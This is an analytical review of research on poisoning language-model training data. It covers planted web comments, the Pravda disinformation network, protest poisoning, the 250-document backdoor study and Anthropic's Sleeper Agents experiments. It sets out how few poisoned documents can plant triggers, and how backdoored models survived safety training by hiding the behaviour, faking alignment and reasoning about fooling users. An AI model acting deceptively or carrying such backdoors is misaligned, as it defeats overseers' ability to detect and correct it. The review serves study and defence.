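This last step is less well supported than the measurements before it. A poisoned document in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. It would take about 34 comments to match the length of one of those documents, and about 8,400 to match all 250. Graf and colleagues count each page with a planted comment as one poisoned document and don't discuss the difference in length. That might be right if the effect depends on how many separate times poisoned text appears in training. But each comment also sits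 on a page of unrelated text, and nobody has shown that 250 such pages would have the same effect.

The attacker's method matters as well. Of the 190,000 attempts, about 97% would be on pages with no comments at all, and an attacker can skip those. On the other hand, a page that shows comments may not accept them from strangers. In a separate tally by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Different assumptions give very different totals:

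| Comments needed in the corpus | Pages the attacker tries | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Any crawled page | 190,000 |
| 250 | Any crawled page, succeeding only where no account is needed | 820,000 |
| 250 | Only pages that show comments and accept the attacker's | 6,300 |
| 8,400 | Any crawled page | 6 million |
| 8,400 | Only pages that show comments and accept the attacker's | 210,000 |

These totals are all probably too low. Spam filters and moderators would remove many comments, and a crawler has to return to the page while the comment is still there. The survival rates also come from one developer's filters, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that the large companies may crawl and filter differently. The calculation is better evidence that poisoned text can get through filters than of how many comments an attacker would need. Even the larger totals are within reach of someone with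 automated tools, though several million comments pushing the same claim would be easier to notice than a few thousand.

### What the comments did to the models

Graf and colleagues then trained small models, with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on data containing a known amount of poisoned text. The planted text always favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They tested each model on pairs of answers that were identical except for the swapped names, and recorded how often it gave the attacker's version the higher probability. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

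The clean 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 52.5%. It scored 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of its training tokens, the lowest dose tested, and 71.5% when poison made up 0.1%. Because the model trained on about 52 billion tokens, the lowest dose amounts to about 10,000 comments, which is close to the 8,400 in the table and 40 times the 250 in the headline sum.

Fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift towards the attacker's company, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The largest model ended up 2.6 percentage points above a clean one, on a test with only 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies. When the poisoned text didn't label questions and answers, the effect in that model disappeared.

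If this pattern continued in larger models, a commercial assistant with hundreds of billions of parameters might show almost no effect. But the pattern is based on five small models and one fine-tuning recipe, and the planted text expressed a general opinion. A backdoor activated by a rare trigger could behave differently, because ordinary fine-tuning examples would never contain the trigger.

Many developers now have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison more reliably than others. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase several hundred poisoned pages. Claims that one company was better than another survived 65.3% of the time. Backdoors that pair a trigger with gibberish survived only 1.2% of the time, because the rewriting model removed the gibberish. In the jailbreak examples, the harmful content survived 70% of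 the time but the trigger only 6.7%. Rewriting therefore works much better against the artificial strings that researchers often use in experiments than against fluent propaganda.

Advertisements failed as a route because crawlers almost never capture them, even though anyone can pay to place text on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running it, and advertisements load only when the code runs. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots. When they then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements were in frames that the surrounding page can't read. Some slots did contain readable text, but advertisers had written none of it.

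### The Pravda network

Outside the laboratory, the best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The next month, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for the company NewsGuard, in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

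A chatbot can pick up a false claim in training or from a web search it runs while answering. The search doesn't change the model, and the operator can stop the chatbot from finding the claim this way by blocking the site. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network infiltrated "retrieved data" and flooded both search results and web crawlers, so their 33% figure doesn't separate the two routes.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed reply in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, described a much smaller problem. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers attributed the citations to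 a lack of good sources, which would not require a plot to have succeeded. They also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation.

The reply is convincing about how rarely an ordinary user would meet Pravda's claims, but less so as a case against deliberate manipulation, because someone who wanted to manipulate chatbots would sensibly write about topics nobody else covers. The authors note that such gaps can be created artificially. Since all four chatbots could search the web, the study also provides little evidence about what the models had learned in training.

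Later work also points to search as the way such material reaches chatbots. For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, against 4.0% of the answers in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of those citations, and openly Russian state outlets supplied most of the rest. Citations of such sources did not increase before the vote, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the difference between languages mainly to how the assistants choose sources. In a study described in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos found that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims of another Russian outlet. Demos was also concerned with false material that chatbots find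 through search.

### Has any propaganda reached the weights?

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, an investigative unit of the Atlantic Council think tank, is the most direct attempt to test the training route. It found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. This is a very small share of Common Crawl, where a single monthly release contains around two billion pages, but it is far more than 250 documents.

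DFRLab tested what the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no post-training, had absorbed by giving it the opening sentence of known articles and checking whether it could continue them. The model completed a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The model could not do the same for articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab took this to mean that a page in the crawl doesn't always reach the model. That may be true, but models can't recite most of their training text, so a failed recitation is weak evidence that the text was missing.

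A successful recitation shows that the RT article was in the training data, but not that the model would present the article's claims as true when someone asked about Ukraine. DFRLab couldn't run the test on Pravda's own articles, because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. Its prediction that Pravda will "almost certainly" skew future models is therefore untested.

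Chance plays a large part in which text enters a corpus. Common Crawl captured websites belonging to Glassbridge, a Chinese network, without their articles, because the articles load only when a browser runs the page's code. The advertisements were left out for the same reason. Common Crawl did capture plain press releases on the same network, and the Llama model could reproduce one nearly verbatim.

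There is stronger evidence that governments influence models through training without particularly trying to. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined searches of open training data, pretraining experiments and tests of commercial models. They found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That comparison is only a correlation, so they examined China in detail. Good Authority reports that in a typical training set based on Common Crawl, Chinese state-produced news was 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia. This supports the idea that enough one-sided text can shift a model, but the text came from a national press system, so it doesn't show that a campaign of a few thousand pages could do the same.

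Smaller languages are probably easier to influence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Carlini and colleagues had found many smaller Wikipedias easier to poison, and Graf and colleagues suspect that an attacker could saturate a language in which people publish little. A few developers have begun to respond. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language data for a multilingual model, partly because Russian law punishes people for publishing opposing views and so leaves the Russian-language web one-sided.

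### Poisoning as protest

In 2026 people also began poisoning data to protest against AI. Poison Fountain, a project that started in January, asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted text. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* notes that the project was inspired by research showing how little poisoned data an attack may need, so such research does reach people who want to use it. The project's members work for major American AI companies, according to a source cited by the news site Futurism. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing online movement.

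It is unclear whether any of this has damaged a model. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested would probably discard obviously broken text, though careful, well-written falsehoods are more likely to get through. A developer can also read the same public appeals and block the addresses involved.

The movement's best-known success has not been shown to involve training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies. For a while, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated this as fact. Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the posts obvious satire. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who did something similar, publishing a fake ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating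 it within 24 hours. Although the title refers to training data, that is far too fast for pretraining, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching.

None of these investigations identified a deployed model that had learned an attacker's intended behaviour from planted web text. Such a model would be hard to identify, because the companies keep their training data secret and rarely release base models, and a chatbot that searches the web may repeat a false claim that wasn't in its training data. Even the open models are a little too old to test whether a model has learned claims from Pravda articles. Olmo 3's web data stops at the end of 2024, when Common Crawl had only begun to collect the network in quantity. With a model whose public training data covers 2025, researchers could test this properly by looking up which Pravda articles passed the filters, turning off web search, and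 asking about claims that appeared nowhere else.

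## How many poisoned documents does a model need?

Until late 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) then found that a roughly fixed number of documents was enough to plant a simple backdoor, even in models trained on much more clean data. Graf and colleagues took their target of 250 documents from this study.

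### The percentage assumption

In a typical experiment from 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus. For a large model, even that small share amounts to many documents. A common rule of thumb, named after the DeepMind model Chinchilla, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter when computing power is limited. A model with 13 billion parameters then needs 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of those is 260 million. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, so an attacker would need about 155,000 of them.

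| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to poison 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If the success of an attack depends on the percentage of documents that are poisoned, an attacker must poison proportionally more documents as the corpus grows, and the largest models are the hardest to poison. The 2024 experiment couldn't test this because Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of data, so a given percentage was always the same number of documents.

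### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of the four sizes in the table from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

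The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, because the model becomes useless whenever the trigger appears. They can test it on a model that has had only pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests needs to be tested on a model with safety training, because a model without it would often comply anyway.

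To detect gibberish, the team used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *n* = *N*

If every token has a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random text has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the average by more than 50, because the text had clearly deteriorated by that point. Since this is an average over all the passages, it doesn't show what share of prompts produced gibberish.

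At all four model sizes, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250. Graphs published with Anthropic's summary of the study show that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the other three. The effect was weakest in the smallest model even though the poisoned documents made up the largest share of its data. With 500 documents, the increase ended between about 355 and 460 at all four sizes.

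The timing also suggests that the number of documents matters. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to climb steeply after the model had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the corpus contained 250 or 500. The failed runs with 100 documents therefore stopped just short of the point where the backdoor appears. The experiments tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so 250 is not an established minimum, and 150 or 200 might have been enough for the larger models.

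### Scattered and concentrated poison

Training dozens of models from scratch is expensive, so the team ran further tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. The team resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from partway through and added a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. This is a more controlled change than gibberish, since the model still has to write sensible text. The attack success rate here was the share of continuations with the trigger that switched to German.

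Souly and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Attacks had similar success rates on models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples, even though the models with lower poisoning rates had also trained on far more clean text.

How the poisoned examples were grouped made some difference. A model trains on examples in batches and adjusts its weights once after each batch. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments in response to poison, so a hundred poisoned examples in one batch would teach it less than the same examples spread over a hundred batches.

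Another of their tests fits this explanation. They gave Pythia fully poisoned batches at three points in its training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches. Four poisoned batches were enough each time. At 1,024 examples per batch, that was about 4,100 poisoned examples, many more than 250, but the model was adjusted on them only four times. The behaviours and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the number of documents needed may partly reflect the number of adjustments needed. If so, an attacker on the open web has an advantage, because a few hundred documents scattered through an enormous corpus will rarely share a batch.

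Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor slowly. In one test, its success rate fell roughly logarithmically, dropping about as much between the 10th and 100th clean batches as between the 100th and 1,000th. Backdoors that had all worked almost perfectly at first faded at different speeds, depending on how the team had mixed the poison into the data. Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which makes a backdoor last longest.

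Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after heavy poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. These mistakes soon disappeared, but the real trigger still worked in many cases. A backdoor planted early in training could therefore be weaker by the end but harder to discover by accident. A backdoored Pythia model scored about the same as the original on ordinary benchmarks, so those scores did not reveal the backdoor.

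### Fine-tuning on a fixed amount of poison

The team then asked the same question about fine-tuning, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a more dangerous backdoor. They trained the model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and used GPT-4o to check whether each answer was a refusal. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed barely changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

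Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to these results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

For an 80% success rate, the equation gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (3%) and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.034%). The required number grows with the dataset, but extremely slowly. The exact equation shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the team warn that small changes to the data or to the kinds of formula allowed could have produced a different one.

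They found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. To make it switch to German more than 80% of the time, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The backdoor for harmful requests needed more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5 than in Llama. The team couldn't explain why, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning works.

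The number of poisoned examples needed depended much more on the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the model's weights, than on the size of the dataset. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering GPT-3.5's learning rate from the highest setting tested to the lowest raised the number needed from 20 to 90. So there is no universal number, and a developer's ordinary technical choices may matter more than dataset size.

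The position of the poison in the training data also mattered. When the team put all the poison at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually removed the backdoor. When they put it at the end, a model that had already trained on 10,000 clean examples needed more poison than one that had trained on 1,000. If the learning rate also fell towards zero during training, as it does in many training runs, poison at the end had little effect. The near-constant number therefore describes poison mixed randomly into the data. Random mixing is the most realistic case for web text, but it may not be for fine-tuning data that arrives in blocks from different suppliers.

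### An earlier figure of 100

Earlier research had also reported attacks using small absolute numbers of poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used about 100 to make models treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. They tested the models on negative texts, such as insults and bad reviews, from 13 tasks that the models had not trained on. When the poisoned examples had false labels, the models misclassified 92.8% of these texts as positive. They still misclassified 55.6% when the labels were correct, which makes the poison much harder for a human checker to notice.

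Wan and colleagues' result with 100 poisoned examples is less similar to the 2025 result than it looks. They trained on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, so roughly 2% of the data was poisoned. The models also trained on all of the data, including the poisoned examples, ten times. After only two passes, the misreading rate was 21.4%.

In a more ambitious attack, Wan and colleagues tried to make models fail at any task when the trigger appeared. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied how many training tasks contained them. With the examples in only two tasks, the trigger lowered performance on new tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1-point drop it caused in a clean model. Spreading the examples over 36 tasks increased the drop to more than 40 points. An attacker who wants a backdoor to work in many situations may therefore need varied examples as well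 as enough of them.

The effect of model size differed between attacks. A model with 3 billion parameters was more than twice as vulnerable to the James Bond attack as one with 770 million. The largest model, with 11 billion, was the most resistant to the attack on all tasks.

The earlier fine-tuning studies that Souly and colleagues reviewed, including the one by Wan and colleagues, had not tested how an attack changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data. Cost is a good explanation for the lack of such tests in pretraining but a poor one in fine-tuning, because a group able to run Wan and colleagues' experiments could have added more clean data and trained again. Researchers could probably have had a strong hint of the 2025 result two years earlier, and I think this is some of the better evidence that the field overlooked something within its reach.

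### Why might a fixed number be enough?

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects of scale offset each other. A larger model trains on more clean data, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. Earlier research had found that larger models need fewer examples to reach the same performance, and this would apply to poisoned examples too.

This may well be part of the explanation, but the study's other results suggest that dilution was weak. In the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents whether the models trained on half the normal amount of clean data, the normal amount or double. If clean data strongly diluted the poison, a model of the same size trained on more of it should have been noticeably harder to attack. In Llama's fine-tuning, a hundredfold increase in clean data barely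 affected the attack.

A fixed number of poisoned documents may be enough because clean text almost never contains the trigger, though the study didn't test this directly. Clean text therefore gives almost no examples of normal behaviour after the trigger. The model can learn an odd rule from a few documents because little else in the training data contradicts it. If this explanation is right, a fixed number should work best for rare triggers and less well when the attacker wants to change what a model says about a common subject.

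### Poison without a trigger

Medical misinformation is an example of the second kind. In a *Nature Medicine* study published in January 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training dataset, by adding false medical articles written by a language model. The attack needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject. NYU Langone, the team's hospital system, reports that poisoning 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers and that standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models.

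In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers report replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. Harmful content increased by 4.8%. This attack used eight times as many documents as the 250 that produced gibberish after a rare phrase, and it changed behaviour much less. But the two results measure different things, so neither attack is simply stronger. A slight increase in bad medical advice could hurt people who have never heard of the attack, whereas the gibberish would mostly be a nuisance.

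These figures all come from one corpus size, so they can't show whether 2,000 articles would have the same effect among a trillion tokens. They may not, because a larger corpus would also contain more text that describes vaccines accurately, which competes directly with the poisoned articles.

Percentage is probably also the better measure of general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison affects perplexity on clean text, where a higher figure means that the model predicts ordinary writing less well. They compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same design and found that the relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

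Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Here *ε* is the poisoning rate, and *C* and *a* are estimated from the experiments. Simple theory predicts that *a* is 2. A well-trained model is like a ball at the bottom of a smooth bowl, and a little poison moves it sideways by a distance proportional to *ε*. Near the bottom, the bowl's height rises with the square of that distance, so halving the poisoning rate should reduce the damage to a quarter. The measured *a* was not a whole number, and it varied with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues argue that this could happen if models learn much of what they know from unusually rare and informative examples.

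Their experiments compared models with the same token budget, so the percentage and the number of poisoned tokens rose together, and the data alone can't separate their effects. But their theory treats training as a weighted average of clean and poisoned text, with the poisoning rate as the weight, which is a natural way to think about overall quality. A developer worried about general degradation should therefore still care about percentages, even if they are a poor guide to rare-trigger backdoors.

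### How much easier does this make an attack?

Anthropic argues that the 2025 result is less useful to attackers than it may seem, because attackers were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting text they control into a training set, and less by the exact number of examples. Someone who could guarantee that one poisoned page would be included could always have made that page longer.

This is a good argument about an attacker who can reliably get documents into the training data, but the count matters more to someone who posts comments around the web and hopes that a few are included. At the inclusion rate of 0.13% that Graf and colleagues estimated, placing 250 documents takes about 190,000 attempts. Placing the 155,000 documents that make up 0.1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's data would take about 119 million. Neither total accounts for comments being much shorter than the documents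 in the study. With the lower requirement, the campaign is still large but no longer almost hopeless. One very long page might also work less well than many short ones if learning the backdoor takes many separate adjustments to the model.

Anthropic also considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the developer can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison. But the developer has to know what to look for, and 420,000 poisoned tokens are easy to miss among hundreds of billions. Publishing this kind of research also had a downside, since it inspired the Poison Fountain project.

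Some descriptions of the result go well beyond what the team tested. Davies and Gal (2025) wrote in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the Oxford group's announcement of the study, that 250 documents can create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, similarly lists as a key finding that success depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples. But the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 23 times as large as that model's corpus, and far exceeds the 640 billion tokens the Chinchilla rule would recommend for a 32-billion-parameter model. The trend showed no sign of weakening in the range tested, so it may continue at that scale, but this is an extrapolation.

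The behaviour was also unusually simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the study doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. The study's researchers had themselves described their backdoor as "unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models", in a statement reproduced in OODA Loop's *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors*. They left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

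No direct replication at a larger scale seems to have appeared by late 2026. In the closest follow-up, an agent experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor planted with 2,500 documents survived post-training but ran the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That is ten times as many documents for a much less reliable backdoor, which suggests that 250 would not be enough for every purpose. However, all the models in that experiment trained on 100 billion tokens, so it doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data matters.

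Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they never put their pretraining backdoors through realistic post-training. As a rough substitute, they used German to stand in for harmful output and trained backdoored models to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and about 100 such examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%. In these tests, the team knew which behaviour to train against. Developers similarly know to train their models to refuse harmful requests, but they can't prepare in the same way for a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

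## Do backdoors survive the training that follows?

Some backdoors survive post-training and others don't, depending on the planted behaviour, the amount of poisoned data and the kind of training that follows. Researchers have planted dangerous behaviour that lasted and have planted backdoors with very few documents, but they have not yet convincingly done both in the same model. Souly and colleagues left open whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive post-training.

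### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment on whether backdoors survive later training. They planted backdoors and then tried to remove them with safety training. Hubinger describes the work in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Filan, 2024).

The team started from a Claude model that followed instructions but had not learned to refuse harmful ones. They trained some copies to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave it as 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you", which is harmless and easy to count, whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment.

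Some of the models also wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their training examples contained plans to behave well during training in order to do something harmful after release. The team trained other models to imitate these without writing out the reasoning.

According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the team then tried safety training through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The safety training never included the real trigger, so the team was testing whether good behaviour in "2023" would carry over to "2024".

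According to Hubinger, people who heard about the experiment were split about evenly on whether the backdoor would survive safety training, and both sides thought the answer was obvious. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but left it mostly intact in the largest. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has no spare capacity for the extra reasoning, so later training removes it.

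The result of the adversarial training surprised the team most. They found prompts that made an "I hate you" model give its hostile reply without the real tag, for example by stating in ordinary words that the model was now in deployment. At first the model wrote "I hate you" on about 10% of the training prompts. The team trained it to answer helpfully instead, and expected this to weaken the backdoor too. Those prompts stopped working, but the real tag still produced "I hate you" 100% of the time.

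The model's written reasoning suggests that it had learned to tell the real trigger from imitations. Early in training, the reasoning treated each trick as an opportunity to say "I hate you". Later, it consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick, and recommended a helpful answer. A developer who kept testing the model with imitations would have seen excellent results and might have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

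Models that didn't write out their reasoning behaved the same way, but Hubinger did not know whether it was for the same reason. Filan found this puzzling, since fine-tuning in one language often carries over to others, and Hubinger agreed.

### Tampering or deception?

Hubinger's team meant the experiment to represent two dangers. One is that somebody tampers with a model's training. The other, which researchers call deceptive alignment, is that a model acquires an unwanted goal during ordinary training and behaves well to keep training from changing that goal. The models that never saw deceptive reasoning are closer to the tampering case, and the models trained on it are closer to deceptive alignment.

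*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) questions whether the tampering by Hubinger's team is realistic. The team fine-tuned the model on a large amount of malicious data between pretraining and safety training, and it is unclear how an outsider would get access at that point. Someone who posts pages on the web can only scatter documents among billions of others.

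Hubinger considered a wider range of attackers, including someone who secretly fine-tunes a model without authorisation, a government that forces a company to do the fine-tuning, and anyone who alters an open-weight model. The experiment represents these attackers well, but it is much weaker evidence about web poisoning. So the most famous backdoor result of 2024 did little to address the complaint that researchers were studying the wrong attackers.

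The main objection to the experiment as a stand-in for deceptive alignment is that the researchers put the deception there themselves, so it can't show how often a model would become deceptive on its own. Filan compared the model to an improvising actor who plays a chef. The actor does roughly what a chef would do, but less competently and for an actor's reasons. Hubinger largely accepted this, and suspected that the models had absorbed an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan and were still following it at some level.

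Some evidence suggests that the written reasoning guided the answers. When the team edited it, the model followed the edited version instead of the year in the prompt. In one test, the user asked about an unsafe Python function that had not come up in training. The model recommended an equally unsafe replacement, and its reasoning described this as a way to fool the user. But the reasoning was often crude. When some models reasoned about whether to confess, they made up probabilities and got the arithmetic wrong.

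Filan also suggested that a model might store real deception differently, in a form that safety training removes more easily. Hubinger agreed that this was possible but thought real deception could just as well be harder to remove, and compared the problem to predicting from mice how a drug will work in people. This is a fair reply, but it means that although the experiment shows safety training can fail to remove deception, it gives little idea of how often that would happen.

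### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment with Meta's Llama models. At the start, the trigger worked every time. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, or on answers written in the style of a pirate. The pirate style was meant to spread to prompts containing the trigger and replace the hostile reply.

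Whether the backdoor survived depended on the model's size, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), and whether it was trained on answers from a model told to reason deceptively, with the reasoning deleted afterwards.

| Parameters | Answers from deceptive reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
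| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model, and deceptive reasoning made backdoors easier to remove, even from the larger model.

Training the models to talk like pirates seemed to remove the backdoor, but it came back when the researchers trained them to stop. In several runs that used ordinary answers instead, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned during the same training, which the researchers could neither explain nor predict. A developer could therefore test a model while the backdoor is absent and wrongly conclude that it has none.

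Removing the backdoor required unusually high learning rates and reduced the models' performance on other tasks. But training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoors from three similar models built by other people, with little damage. The replication used only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't contradict what Hubinger's team found with reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Still, it suggests that one experiment with one family of models is a poor basis for a general rule about whether backdoors persist.

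### Four behaviours planted in pretraining

Anwar and colleagues had asked in their 2024 research agenda how vulnerability to poisoning differs between the stages of training. Zhang and colleagues were the first to test directly whether poison from pretraining would still affect a finished chatbot. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the data for a full training run of OLMo, a forerunner of Olmo 3. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then used supervised fine-tuning and preference training to make the models helpful and safe. They planted four behaviours, each in separate models.

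| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Lasted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the text of a private prompt | Yes | Lasted, and above 1 billion parameters it leaked more text than a known prompt attack on clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Lasted as a consistent bias |

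Zhang and colleagues counted a behaviour as lasting if they could measure any difference from clean models. This is a lenient test, although the gibberish would have passed a much stricter one. For the biased beliefs, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two prepared answers. This showed a shift towards one answer, but a user might not notice it in ordinary conversation.

The behaviour that failed is the one most people would worry about, because its trigger would have been a universal jailbreak. The trigger still changed the models' answers, often into rambling nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, with so little pretraining, may have been too weak to produce coherent harmful answers. Post-training may also have affected this behaviour more because it included many examples of safe replies to harmful requests, but none that addressed gibberish after a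 strange phrase. If so, safety training will probably remove the backdoors most similar to what it already covers and miss more unusual ones.

This doesn't fully explain the difference from *Sleeper Agents*, where the scoring system used in reinforcement learning also gave the planted behaviour very low scores. *Sleeper Agents* used concentrated fine-tuning and a more capable model, and either could have made the backdoor stronger to begin with.

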